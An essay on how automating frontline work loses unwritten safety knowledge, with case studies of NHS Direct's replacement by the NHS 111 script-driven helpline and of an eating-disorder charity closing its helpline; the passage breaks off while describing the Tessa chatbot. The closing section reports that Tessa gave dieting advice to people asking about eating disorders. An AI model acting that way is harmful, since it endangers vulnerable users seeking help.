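# Loss of frontline safety knowledge when human roles are automated

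## Frontline knowledge, specifications and tests

When an organisation automates work, it can lose safety knowledge that its staff never wrote down. Much of this knowledge is held by frontline workers, such as call handlers, moderators, nurses and care assistants, who deal directly with the people a service is for. They learn which users are at risk and where the official rules fail. Developers of AI systems often learn about the work from manuals, policies and stored records instead, so what frontline workers know may never reach the system that replaces them.

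An incident in a British doctors' surgery shows what this knowledge can look like. A patient rang to ask for more co-codamol, a painkiller that contains the opioid codeine. The clerk who answered saw a note on the screen about possible overuse. She remembered that a doctor had recently raised the patient's allowance from 100 tablets to 200, and began typing a message to the doctor. An administrator doing other work nearby had overheard, and called across the room that the clerk should look for a letter from the out-of-hours service, because the patient had made an urgent request for medication there at the weekend. The clerk found no letter. They concluded that nobody had scanned it in yet, and the clerk left herself a note to come back to it later that day.

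The incident may or may not have been a near miss, but the administrator knew something missing from the patient's record and saw that it mattered for this request. The incident comes from *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (2011), by Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues, who spent 395 hours observing staff in four practices. Receptionists there treated more than half of repeat-prescription requests as exceptions, usually because the drug, dose or timing differed from the electronic list. Policy documents did not mention the judgement receptionists used to resolve these exceptions, and doctors were often unaware of it.

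### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in practice but has not put, or cannot fully put, into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives examples. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to something else, such as the road or the patient, and so cannot report the cues, and that turning full attention to them spoils the performance.

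He also mentions the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking. Most case notes record much less than a photograph does, so it may be hard to recover a worker's judgement from them.

Some tacit knowledge is easier to write down than the rest. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", either because someone is keeping it secret or because the person who has it has not realized that anyone else needs it. People can write it down, at least a bit at a time. The administrator's knowledge of the weekend request was relational, and it came out as soon as there was an occasion to share it.

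Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people can in principle make it explicit, and he counts building a machine as one way to do this. His sense of "explicit" is too loose for someone writing a manual, because a correct theory of balance will not keep a beginner upright.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and its members learn it by taking part. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baking, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard is social. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he accepts that some future genius might explain the social and so remove the limit.

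Collins also stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to anyone who lacks them, so a nurse's know-how will not divide neatly among them. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence concerns interactions between people, not facts about a collective. If Turner is right, the third kind, collective knowledge, is less difficult to capture than it looks. Builders of workplace AI have used Collins's scheme to describe the limits of their own systems. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes a shared AI memory for organisations, predicts that such a memory will approximate only relational knowledge, and only the traces of it that surface while people work with the system.

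Relational knowledge deserves the most attention for safety purposes, because its loss is the most avoidable. To prevent that loss, someone has to question frontline workers well, for instance in structured interviews about past incidents.

### Specifications, evaluations and edge cases

Whoever builds a replacement system has to decide what it should do. The specification is the written or learned statement of that decision. It includes rules, prompts and policies, as well as training targets, such as a set of answers that reviewers preferred. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between material that developers supply to a model while it runs (prompts, workflow descriptions, stored documents, memories of earlier sessions) and patterns that the model's parameters have absorbed in training. A supervisor can often find what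 is missing from a prompt by reading it, but nobody can do this with the parameters.

Evaluation uses selected cases and criteria to test whether a system behaves as it should. A system can pass every test and still fail in use if the people who wrote the tests did not know which cases to include. Frontline workers can help by writing the rubric, a weighted list of criteria for scoring answers, but only if someone invites them.

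The cases that test-writers miss are often edge cases, meaning rare or unusual situations that the normal rules do not handle well. Any particular exception may come up only once a year, yet the surgery receptionists met some exception in every second request. Most were mundane, like a tablet under a different name. The co-codamol call was a true edge case, but at first it looked much like the mundane ones.

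The same surgery shows how a specification can lose detail. Its administrative staff had built up a long folder of informal notes on handling prescriptions. A doctor used the folder to write a much shorter official protocol, but the staff kept working from the folder, which one clerk called "the idiot's guide". A developer who asked the surgery for its procedure would presumably have received the doctor's version.

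### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers have a pair of terms for this. Work-as-imagined is what people assume, openly or not, about how they or others should do a job. Work-as-done is how people actually do it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics in 1955. People also imagine their own work, he points out, but they notice a mismatch quickly and adjust. Managers and designers imagine other people's work, usually from somewhere else, with information that is late or partly out of date and with little chance of correction. They have to imagine the surrounding conditions as well: that the letter has arrived, or that the computer is working. (In one of the four surgeries the screens regularly froze, and receptionists took notes by hand until they recovered.)

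They also tend to imagine a job as a list of tasks. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a mistake, because tasks depend on one another and on the setting. The administrator who overheard the call was coding patient records at the time, a task that looks well suited to automation. Software could have coded every record correctly, but nobody would have been at the next desk to overhear the call.

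Hollnagel does not regard the gap as a fault in itself. He also doubts that rewriting the manual to match practice would close it, since practice keeps changing. Another of the surgeries handled the gap differently. Its protocol required receptionists to pass any request they were unsure about to a doctor, and included a form for doing so. Passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority is called escalation. Such a rule can cover dangers that its author never thought of, provided that the person following it becomes unsure at the right moments. If software applies the same rule, the protection depends on whether it flags the same cases.

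### An argument with four premises

The worry about automation then comes down to four premises.

1. Frontline staff know about risks that the documents omit.
2. Developers build and test the replacement system from those documents and from records.
3. The gap therefore passes into the system.
4. Once the staff leave, the gap is harder to find and to fill.

The surgery study supports the claim that staff know more than the documents contain, at least in four practices that were willing to have observers. A later systematic review, *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, also found that receptionists were pivotal to safe care, often without recognition. But workers may be wrong or biased. In one of the four surgeries, a software alert warned that a patient was taking too little olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and a receptionist dismissed it, saying that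 they didn't do anything about under-use. The clerk in the co-codamol case had also recognised the caller's address as the local unit for homeless families, and such knowledge can protect a patient or prejudice the staff against her.

*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI deployments in American social work, home health care and schools, and describes a pattern in which developers leave workers out of design and choose evaluations that favour the software. Forsythe similarly complained in 1993 that developers of rule-based expert systems left social and maintenance activities out of their idea of "work". The strongest objection is that records may hold more frontline knowledge than people think. Ekelhart and colleagues give an example in which a support worker replaces an assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved hardship exception. The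 log keeps both versions, a quality team turns the correction into a model answer, and training on the pair can carry the worker's judgement into the next assistant after the worker has gone. The example is only an illustration, though each step uses an existing technique. It works only for judgement that passes through the software, which excludes, for instance, a remark called across a reception office.

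Workers may also hold back once they know what the records are for. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals complete a simulated work task and then asked whether their organisation could reuse the material, with either an AI system or human colleagues as the randomly assigned recipient. Participants agreed less often when the recipient was an AI system. Those who agreed to AI reuse released conversations less often than finished work or written reasoning. The participants worked in human resources, marketing, sales and management, so the result applies to nurses or moderators only by analogy. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, found the same reluctance in a large survey experiment with full-time American workers.

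Evidence from one hospital suggests that tests can fail to reveal frontline knowledge left out when a tool was built. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers in an American radiology department through 11 months of 2019 as they assessed five AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores, which measured how often a tool's output matched labels that qualified experts had given to the images, but none met expectations in the hospital's own trials. The labels recorded experts' conclusions but not the practices they use to deal with uncertain images. For instance, one tool judged a single mammogram, whereas doctors draw on several sources of information. Because the developers used such labels both to train and to test the tools, the accuracy scores could not reveal the omission.

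Those were image classifiers from 2019, and modern models learn much tacit practice from data without anyone spelling it out. In November 2019, for example, a woman in Ohio rang 911 and ordered a pizza. The dispatcher, Tim TenEyck, told her she had the wrong number, but when she insisted, he realised that she was reporting domestic violence and could not speak freely. He then got the details through yes-or-no questions, according to CNN's *Woman calls 911 to report domestic violence allegation* (2019). TenEyck said that nobody had ever had training for such a call, but he also said, in ABC7 News' *Woman calls 911, 'orders pizza' to signal domestic violence* (2019), "You see it on Facebook". Because the trick was on the public web, a language model trained on web text might well handle the call better than a system built from a dispatch manual.

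As for what happens after staff leave, Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, proposes a mechanism. Output still looks fine, managers infer that the capability behind it has survived, and they discover otherwise when something breaks. This is a conceptual paper that leans mostly on software engineering and has no new data. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to put a number on the risk. Working at the AI lab of the bank Santander, they score each job from 0 to 1 for the tacit knowledge that automation would destroy:

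$$E = 0.4\,(1-c) + 0.3\,i + 0.3\,m$$

Here *c* is how far documents can capture the job, *i* is how irreversible the loss would be, and *m* is how critical the job is. A job that scores 0.70 or more stays with a human. The weights, which the lab's own experts agreed on, are debatable, and so is the threshold. The lab's example of a senior role with five years' experience, high expert judgement and high error impact scores only about 0.56, so tacit knowledge alone would not keep that role with a human.

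The strongest objection to this last premise is that organisations can rehire former staff, who keep their expertise when they leave. Rehiring works for knowledge that one person holds, but rehiring only the clerk or only the administrator would not restore what the two knew together from sitting within earshot of each other.

### What would count as evidence of loss

Frontline knowledge is lost when staff used to recognise a certain kind of case and act on it, the written material did not cover it, and the new arrangement no longer catches it. A chatbot that gives advice its own manual forbids is a different kind of failure, because the developers had the knowledge and did not apply it properly. Nor is knowledge lost when the chatbot misses a danger that the previous staff also missed.

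Swinglehurst and colleagues compared the written protocol, the staff's account of what they did, and what observers saw them do. The same method could record which problems staff catch before their roles are automated. Putting similar cases through the replacement system would then show which of those problems it misses. The observation has to happen while the staff are still there, but an organisation that is about to automate seldom has much reason to pay for months of it.

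The remaining evidence is weaker. Former staff can testify, but some will have a grievance, and the surgery researchers warn that workers typically cannot describe what they do unless they are doing it. Specific warnings that staff gave before the change and that later proved correct are stronger evidence. So are failures that returning staff could fix but that could not be fixed from the documentation. Worse overall figures prove little by themselves, because an organisation that cuts staff may change its budget, caseload or opening hours at the same time. Gains also have to be counted alongside losses. If a system misses the weekend painkiller request but acts on the untaken antipsychotic, some knowledge has been lost, but patients may still be safer.

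## Nurses replaced by call handlers and software on England's health helpline

In 2013 England's National Health Service (NHS) began to replace NHS Direct, a telephone helpline on which nurses advised callers, with NHS 111. Call handlers on the new line have no clinical training and follow a computer program. Researchers had interviewed nurses while they still worked on NHS Direct, and investigators later analysed some of the NHS 111 calls that went wrong. Nobody tested both services on the same calls, so any comparison has to rely on interviews, activity figures and investigations of a few deaths.

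### From NHS Direct to NHS 111

Both services used decision-support software, which leads a worker through questions and recommends an action, such as staying at home, seeing a general practitioner (GP) or going to an emergency department. In 2000 NHS Direct had about 1,000 nurses at 17 sites. They did telephone triage, judging how urgently a caller needed care and who should provide it. Nurses who disagreed with a recommendation could override it.

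A call handler (officially a "health advisor") answers NHS 111 calls using a program called NHS Pathways. The handler first asks questions to rule out immediate threats to life, then picks the caller's main symptom. This opens a "pathway", a branching series of questions that starts with the most serious possibilities and works down to milder ones. The pathway ends in a "disposition", meaning a type of care and a time limit for getting it. NHS England (2026) explained in a letter to a coroner that the program rules out serious causes until a safe level of care remains, and does not make a diagnosis.

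There were decent reasons for the change. Callers got one memorable number, and the service could take far more calls. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told the House of Commons that NHS 111 was taking 12 million calls a year, compared with 4 million for NHS Direct three years earlier (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 26th January 2016*, 2016). Call handlers are also cheaper than nurses and quicker to train. In the same debate, Heidi Alexander, the opposition's health spokeswoman, said that some had as little as six weeks' training. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* records that, after pilots in four areas, the last part of England switched over in 2014, and that the line was receiving more than 19 million calls a year by 2019/20.

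### What the nurses did with the software

For *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (2004), O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses at 12 sites during 2000. Two-thirds of the nurses had at least ten years of clinical experience. They liked having the software because it prompted them with questions, covered fields they knew little about and gave them some protection if a patient came to harm. Only one nurse felt confident about working without it.

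But the nurses did much that the software could not. Some callers exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down, so the nurses probed. One nurse said that a caller reporting chest pain might turn out, on questioning, to have just eaten a banana and lain down. The nurses listened to how callers spoke as well as what they said, and built a picture of a patient they could not see. They took account of long-standing conditions and past illnesses that the software sometimes could not use. When the software did not cover a problem, the nurse decided alone.

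Nurses who disagreed with a recommendation could override it with a more or less urgent one, unless their managers objected. At some sites, managers did not let them choose a less urgent one.

Experienced nurses also steered the software towards the answer they already thought right. They had learned the questions in the common guidelines and the recommendations these led to, so they could choose a guideline, and a route through it, that would produce that answer. One nurse described this as "somehow making the guideline work for you".

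This evidence comes from the nurses' own accounts of their work. Managers at most sites picked the candidates for interview, so the sample may lean towards nurses they thought well of. One nurse admitted that in busy periods, when similar calls came one after another, she sometimes handled them mechanically.

### How the nurses' work vanished from the record

These habits explain how a nurse could decide the outcome of a call and leave hardly any trace of it. Suppose a caller with chest pain reaches an experienced nurse. She knows the software's questions, so she asks about meals and posture before opening any guideline. She notices that the caller is not short of breath. She concludes that this is probably indigestion, and she knows the chest-pain guideline would produce a very urgent recommendation almost at once. So she opens a guideline for stomach problems instead and answers its questions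 truthfully. The software recommends a GP appointment, and she passes that on.

The log now shows a guideline, some answers and a recommendation that the nurse followed. It may not show that the caller mentioned chest pain, what the nurse asked first, or which guideline she decided against and why. The call also does not count as an override, because she did what the software recommended.

Nurses had good reason to work like this, because an override could expose them to blame and some managers discouraged it. By steering instead, a nurse could get the patient the care she thought right and still have a record that showed her following the rules.

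A count of overrides would therefore understate what the nurses contributed. A manager reading the logs would see nurse and software agreeing on most calls, and might reasonably question whether the nurse was needed. But the nurses' contribution can also be overstated. O'Cathain and colleagues found that nurses absorbed the software's script until they took it for their own knowledge, so some of what felt like nursing judgement had come from the software.

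Steering probably also hid faults in the software. A nurse who works around a bad question solves the problem for that caller, but the people who maintain the software may never hear about it.

*Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (Pope, Halford and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of NHS Pathways in three services before the national launch of NHS 111. It describes the program as based on clinical evidence that its developers kept under review, so the program's gaps did not necessarily come from NHS Direct's logs. Clinical evidence is a better foundation than old call records, but it gave the developers no obvious way to learn what nurses had been doing between the questions.

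### Call handlers develop know-how too

In nearly 500 hours of observation, Pope and colleagues found that call handlers did more than mechanically read out a script. At an ambulance service, one handler overrode the program to send an ambulance to an anxious elderly woman who had trouble speaking and hearing and had already explained herself to two services. The handler said, "That was naughty." At an out-of-hours GP service, managers accepted that handlers should not put dying patients through the full set of questions, since a doctor would have to see them quickly anyway.

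The call handlers develop some tacit knowledge of their own, mostly about callers and the system, and less often about what a very sick child sounds like. The ambulance service found that it needed clinical knowledge close by. The developers had tried with little success to build complex cases into the software, and managers added "clinical supervisors", usually a nurse or paramedic, to help the call handlers.

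A 2017 study by Turnbull and colleagues used 356 hours of observation to examine how NHS 111 call handlers manage risk. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found handlers deferring decisions to clinicians, and cites it as evidence that triage by non-clinicians is too cautious. Deferring seems sensible for someone with a few weeks' training. But observing call handlers can only show how they treat risk, not how many of the people they reassured were seriously ill.

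### What the pilots measured

The main evaluation of the change has a similar gap. *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), led by the health researcher Janette Turner, compared four pilot areas with three control areas over the two years before the launch and the year after it. In that year NHS 111 triaged 277,163 calls. The government had hoped the line would reduce pressure on emergency services, but emergency ambulance calls, emergency department attendances and use of urgent care showed no overall change. Ambulance incidents, in which an ambulance reaches a patient, rose by 2.9% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%). Total activity in the emergency and urgent care system rose by between 4.7% and 12% a month, depending on the site. Calls to NHS Direct, which was still running, fell by 19.3%.

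BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* reported 24 extra ambulance incidents for every 1,000 calls triaged. The researchers thought a system for people without clinical expertise was bound to err on the side of caution.

These figures measure how often people used services, so a missed illness may not appear in them. If a call handler tells the parents of a child with a dangerous infection to let him sleep, no ambulance goes out and the figures look slightly better. The study is also a weak test of nurses against call handlers, because nurses still took 28% of the triaged calls in the pilots. NHS Direct itself ran three of the four sites.

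Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites*, asked five clinicians to review 54 cases, which the researchers had not chosen at random. The clinicians judged that the calls had generally ended in the right disposition. But even a random sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of including a dangerous error that happens once in 1,000 calls.

### The death of William Mead

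William Mead, a 12-month-old boy from Cornwall, died on 14 December 2014 of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. He had been ill for six to eight weeks with a chest infection, and GPs had seen him six times. The day before he died, his mother Melissa rang NHS 111. The call handler went through the questions and did not identify him as seriously ill. An out-of-hours GP then spoke to the family, heard that William was sleeping peacefully, and advised them to leave him until morning.

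In findings published in January 2016, NHS England's investigators concluded that NHS Pathways had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis", as quoted in Pulse's *NHS 111 'not sensitive enough' to pick up potentially fatal conditions*. One red flag it missed was a sudden drop in temperature. They also concluded that its structured questions did not easily pick up subtle changes in a deteriorating child.

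According to Healthcare Leader, the investigators also thought that, given William's history, the call handler should have recognised the call as complex and asked a clinician for help. Nursing Standard's *Mother of baby who died of sepsis...* reports that the handler missed chances to ask more about his breathing and his limp body. The investigators did not call these serious failings. Hunt told the Commons that NHS 111 trained its staff not to deviate from the script, so it is hard to blame the handler for following it.

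William's crying could be heard in the background throughout the call. The investigators believed that a doctor or nurse would probably have recognised the cries of a child in distress and seen that he needed urgent attention, according to BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'*. Of the findings, this one bears most directly on tacit knowledge, because the NHS Direct nurses said they listened for this kind of cue. The call handler could hear the cries but had no clinical experience to help interpret them. However, the investigators were giving an opinion about a hypothetical call, and they already knew that William had died.

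Clinicians had also missed William's illness. According to BBC News' *The wider lessons of William's death*, nobody took his heart rate at an appointment two days before he died, when it was probably raised. His GP's notes were incomplete, and the advice to his parents about what to do if he got worse was vague. The out-of-hours GP could not see his records, so did not know how often doctors had already seen him. The investigators suspected that pressure on GPs to prescribe fewer antibiotics and refer fewer patients to hospital had contributed. William also did not have all the classic signs of sepsis. The investigators thought he would probably have survived if any one of several things had gone differently.

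The absence of a nurse on the telephone was one of several causes. The Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union, had complained months earlier about the loss of experience when NHS Direct closed. It was probably right, though a union has an interest in saying so. But six GP appointments and a telephone conversation with a doctor had not saved William, and a nurse might also have missed his illness.

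An NHS Direct nurse had missed a very similar case four years earlier, according to the Health Service Ombudsman's *An avoidable death of a three-year-old child from sepsis*. Sam Morrish, from Devon, was vomiting in December 2010 when his mother rang the helpline. She told the nurse that his vomit contained brown lumps and "glutinous" strands. The nurse opened the right algorithm but answered "no" to its question about blood in the vomit. A "yes" would have sent Sam to an emergency department as soon as possible. Instead she made a non-urgent referral to an out-of-hours GP service, and Sam died early the next morning. The ombudsman found that, even with the wrong answer entered, she knew enough to see that he needed more than a non-urgent referral, because he had a fever and fast, shallow breathing and had not passed urine since mid-morning. The ombudsman saw no evidence that she had applied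 any critical thinking when she chose the referral.

This case involved one nurse on one evening during a flu epidemic, so it does not show whether nurses did better on average. But it does mean that NHS Direct cannot be used as a baseline in which staff reliably caught sepsis in small children.

### The questions added in 2016

NHS England held back the next version of NHS Pathways so that it could add changes for young children. NHS England (2016) listed them. From 9 May 2016:

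- For newborns, infants and toddlers, the relevant pathways would include a question asking whether the child was "severely ill" and had cold extremities, subject to satisfactory testing.
- If a caller described a child under one as cool, cold or clammy, with no other symptoms on the "core temperature" question, the program could no longer recommend anything less urgent than going to an emergency department within an hour.
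- For children aged one to five, the question about confusion got fuller supporting information, in line with the version for older children. A positive answer would lead at least to urgent primary care within two hours.

These three changes might not have saved William. None of them concerned crying. The rule about cool or clammy children applied only to those under one, and he was 12 months old. The new question about cold hands or feet covered his age group, but it would have helped only if his were cold and someone on the call was ready to describe him as severely ill.

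NHS England also widened the range of "complex" calls that handlers should pass to a clinician, and wanted handlers to check that callers accepted the outcome as reasonable. It looked into having handlers open by asking about recent contact with the NHS, which might have revealed William's six GP appointments.

### The death of Oliver Shelley

Eleven years after NHS 111 launched nationally, a call about another serious infection went wrong in a different way. Oliver Shelley, aged 17, died on 22 July 2024 of meningococcal septicaemia, a blood infection with bacteria that can also cause meningitis. In *Oliver Shelley*, the coroner, Henderson (2026), wrote that Oliver's parents rang 999, the emergency number, where the ambulance service also used NHS Pathways. They reported vomiting, reduced consciousness and a rash that did not fade under pressure, and said they feared meningitis.

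The call handler could not decide which symptom to treat as the main one. Six minutes into the call, the handler asked a senior colleague, who was not a clinician, whether there was a meningitis pathway. There was none. The case then went into a queue for a clinician, and the handler told the parents to expect a call within 20 minutes. The call came after an hour and 41 minutes. By then they had taken Oliver to hospital themselves, and he died there that night.

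In her report of 11 May 2026, Henderson raised concerns about the lack of a sepsis algorithm. The ambulance service had accepted that the handling of the call broke its rules, but its investigation also found that call handlers struggled to triage several signs of possible sepsis at once.

NHS England replied on 1 July that the program already screened for sepsis. If the handler had chosen behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache as the main problem, the program would have asked whether Oliver could carry on with normal activities. He could not, so it would then have asked about a rash that does not fade. A "yes" would have sent an ambulance in the second most urgent category. More than 100 pathways contain both questions.

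The specification contained the knowledge more than 100 times, but the call handler never reached it. The handler did not know where the routes led, which the NHS Direct nurses had relied on to guide calls. Someone who knew that four symptoms led to the rash question could have picked any of those symptoms.

No nurse had lost a job on this line, however, because ambulance services commonly used non-clinical staff to answer 999 calls. Before NHS Pathways, call handlers at the ambulance service that Pope and colleagues studied took a name and address and usually sent an ambulance. If Oliver's service had once worked the same way, that cruder method would have served him better.

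NHS England's design makes sense for callers who do not suspect sepsis, probably the majority. It is less helpful when a caller names the disease at the start. The program could presumably have an entry for suspected meningitis that led straight to the same two questions without diagnosing anything, but NHS England did not offer one.

### Whether repairs can replace judgement

NHS England updates the program about every 12 weeks, and staff have to train on each new version. This is a real advantage over relying on nurses, because a question added to the program comes up on every call where the handler opens the right pathway. A nurse who learns from a frightening call may tell a few colleagues, but the service loses her knowledge when she leaves.

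But the questions can be repaired after an incident only if someone notices the incident and traces it to them. William's death was initially recorded as natural causes. The investigation followed a year-long campaign by his parents, according to The Independent. Almost 17 months passed between his death and the new questions. Many other errors must cause less harm, or involve parents who campaign less persistently, and some of those will never lead to a repair. When experienced nurses directed the calls, they could correct a fault during the call, before it hurt anyone.

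Repairs also work only for signs that a caller can report in answer to a question, such as "Are his hands and feet cold?" It is harder to write a question that gets a worried parent to describe a cry the way a children's nurse would hear it.

Each new question also makes calls longer, which means longer queues unless the service hires more people. Hunt promised the Commons to make the questions more sensitive to sepsis, but in the same debate he complained of a "barrage of questions", some of which seemed meaningless to callers. In 2022 nearly 18% of callers hung up before they reached a health advisor, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call prior to triage*, and delays in answering may be one reason.

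Gisela Stuart, who had set up NHS Direct as a minister, told the Commons that one of the first cases to prompt a review of its algorithms had involved meningitis. She warned Hunt that looking at the algorithms alone would not be enough. Oliver's death eight years later suggests that she was right, since more sepsis questions would not have helped a call handler who could not reach the existing ones.

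### What escalation restores

The other safeguard is to pass difficult calls to a clinician. NHS England requires a clinician to be available to call handlers at all times. Handlers are taught "If in doubt, shout," and have to seek help when a call includes three "not sure" answers, the caller cannot identify a main symptom, or the handler reaches the limits of their own understanding.

Such rules depend on the right person having doubts. William's call handler apparently had too little doubt to ask for help. Oliver's parents were sure of what they saw, so a count of "not sure" answers would not have caught the problem. Oliver's call handler had doubts and acted on them, but consulted a non-clinician first and then put the case into a slow queue. The ambulance service has since told staff to involve a clinician earlier when symptoms are multiple or unclear, and has introduced software, the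 Intelligent Clinical Queue, to move higher-risk patients forward.

Escalation used to be quicker in some places. Philippa Whitford, a doctor and MP, recalled in the Commons debate that NHS Direct nurses originally sat in local out-of-hours GP centres, where a nurse who was unsure could hand the phone to a doctor. Help also came from someone within earshot at the surgery with the co-codamol call.

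About half of NHS 111 callers now get a second triage from a clinician, usually a nurse, who calls them back. Sexton and colleagues compared the first and second triage for 98,946 such calls to three providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. They linked each call to hospital records for the following 24 hours.

| Measure | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Of patients who went to an emergency department, share rated as needing care within 6 hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
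| Of patients admitted to hospital, share rated as needing care within 6 hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| Of patients rated as needing care within 2 hours, share who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Of patients whom the emergency department found to need immediate or very urgent care, share rated as needing care within 1 hour | 52.5% | 23.2% |

The call handlers and their software caught more of the patients who ended up in hospital than the clinicians did, but they did it by rating most people as urgent. They rated 71% of these callers as needing care within two hours, compared with 20% after a clinician had spoken to them. The clinicians were much better at recognising who could wait.

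The clinicians also differed in how often patients they had rated as non-urgent needed hospital admission within a day. The odds varied about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians. A similar variation among nurses on Scotland's helpline was the starting point for *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007).

The comparison has weaknesses. Callers tend to follow advice, so a clinician who advises someone to go to hospital partly causes the attendance that makes the advice look accurate. The clinicians also spoke to patients later than the call handlers did and used different software. The data leave out everyone whom a call handler had sent straight to an emergency department or advised to look after themselves.

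Even so, the results suggest that escalation mainly restores the ability to tell urgent callers from less urgent ones, which saves many callers an unnecessary trip. It also restores some safety, since the same team had earlier found that clinicians raised the urgency of about 12% of calls and lowered it for 74%. But it cannot help callers who are never escalated, and William's family did speak to a doctor after the call handler.

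The NHS launched NHS 111 online in 2017. It has no call handler to escalate a case. Users answer an algorithm's questions, and a health professional may ring back if the answers warrant it. People completed 661,987 sessions in April 2024, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. About 10% ended in a recommendation for an ambulance, 11% for emergency treatment and 8% for self-care. In July 2026 NHS England still described NHS Pathways as a structured algorithm for telephone, online and face-to-face use, with trained people asking the questions on calls.

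An AI system that listened to calls could in principle use what typed answers leave out, such as the sound of a child's cry, if its developers had recordings and knew what later happened to the patients. NHS 111 online does not receive sound. It is for people over the age of five, so the parents of a child as young as William or Sam have to ring.

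## An eating-disorder helpline replaced by a chatbot

Unlike NHS 111, which kept a person on the line, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American charity in its field, closed its helpline in 2023 after more than 20 years. It directed people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. Within a week of the plan making the news, NEDA had to withdraw Tessa as well, because it was giving dieting advice to people who asked about eating disorders. This was partly a case of software failing at a job people had done well, but much of what went wrong had little to do with anything that only the helpline staff knew.

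### The closure

People could reach the helpline by phone, online chat or text. NEDA said it had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any one time, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Other reports put the number of volunteers at about 200. Abbie Harper, one of the paid associates, wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that the associates trained the volunteers, monitored every emergency and took over the conversation if they had to. Some of the associates had recovered from eating disorders themselves.

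Demand more than doubled during the pandemic, and Harper wrote that contacts about suicide, self-harm and child protection nearly tripled. The helpline still received 69,718 requests in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. The associates asked for more staff and ongoing training. When they did not get them, they set about forming a union. Events then moved quickly in 2023:

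- 17 March: The associates voted for the union by four votes to none, according to the NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). (The NLRB, or National Labor Relations Board, is the federal agency that runs union elections.)
- 27 March: The NLRB certified the result.
- 31 March: NEDA told the associates that they would lose their jobs, and told the volunteers that the helpline was ending.
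- 24 May: The broadcaster NPR reported the closure.
- 29 May: Sharon Maxwell, a consultant and activist, described on Instagram the diet advice she had received from Tessa.
- 30 May: NEDA took Tessa offline.
- 1 June: The helpline's online chat closed. Its phone line had already stopped taking calls.

Harper called the closure "union busting, plain and simple". The union filed a charge alleging unlawful dismissal and refusal to bargain, but withdrew it on 31 May, according to the NLRB's *NEDA* (2023). The agency therefore never ruled on the motive for the closure.

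NEDA denied that replacing the helpline was connected with the union. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, said that the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and that replies to messages could take six to 11 days. Many of the people who contacted it were suicidal or suffering abuse, and the volunteers had no crisis training. Managers also told volunteers that duties to report self-harm and child abuse had increased NEDA's legal risk and insurance premiums.

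Both accounts could be true. The associates had complained of the same overload, but they wanted NEDA to hire people. The dispute matters here mainly because managers fighting with their staff are unlikely to ask them what a new system should be able to do.

NEDA also denied that Tessa was a replacement. A spokesperson told Vice that it was "a completely different program offering" (*Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*). But on the call of 31 March, the chair of NEDA's board told the associates that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa". Liz Thompson, the chief executive, later said that NEDA had made two separate decisions and caused confusion by announcing them together. She may well be right about what NEDA intended, but someone who came to the website in June hoping to chat with a NEDA volunteer would have found a link to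 another charity's crisis text service and, if it had still been running, Tessa.

### How Tessa worked, and what the supplier changed

A team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built Tessa with money from NEDA. The chatbot delivered a prevention course, Body Positive, to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The course had an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as the ideal of thinness, exercise and bingeing. The researchers encouraged users to complete two conversations a week.

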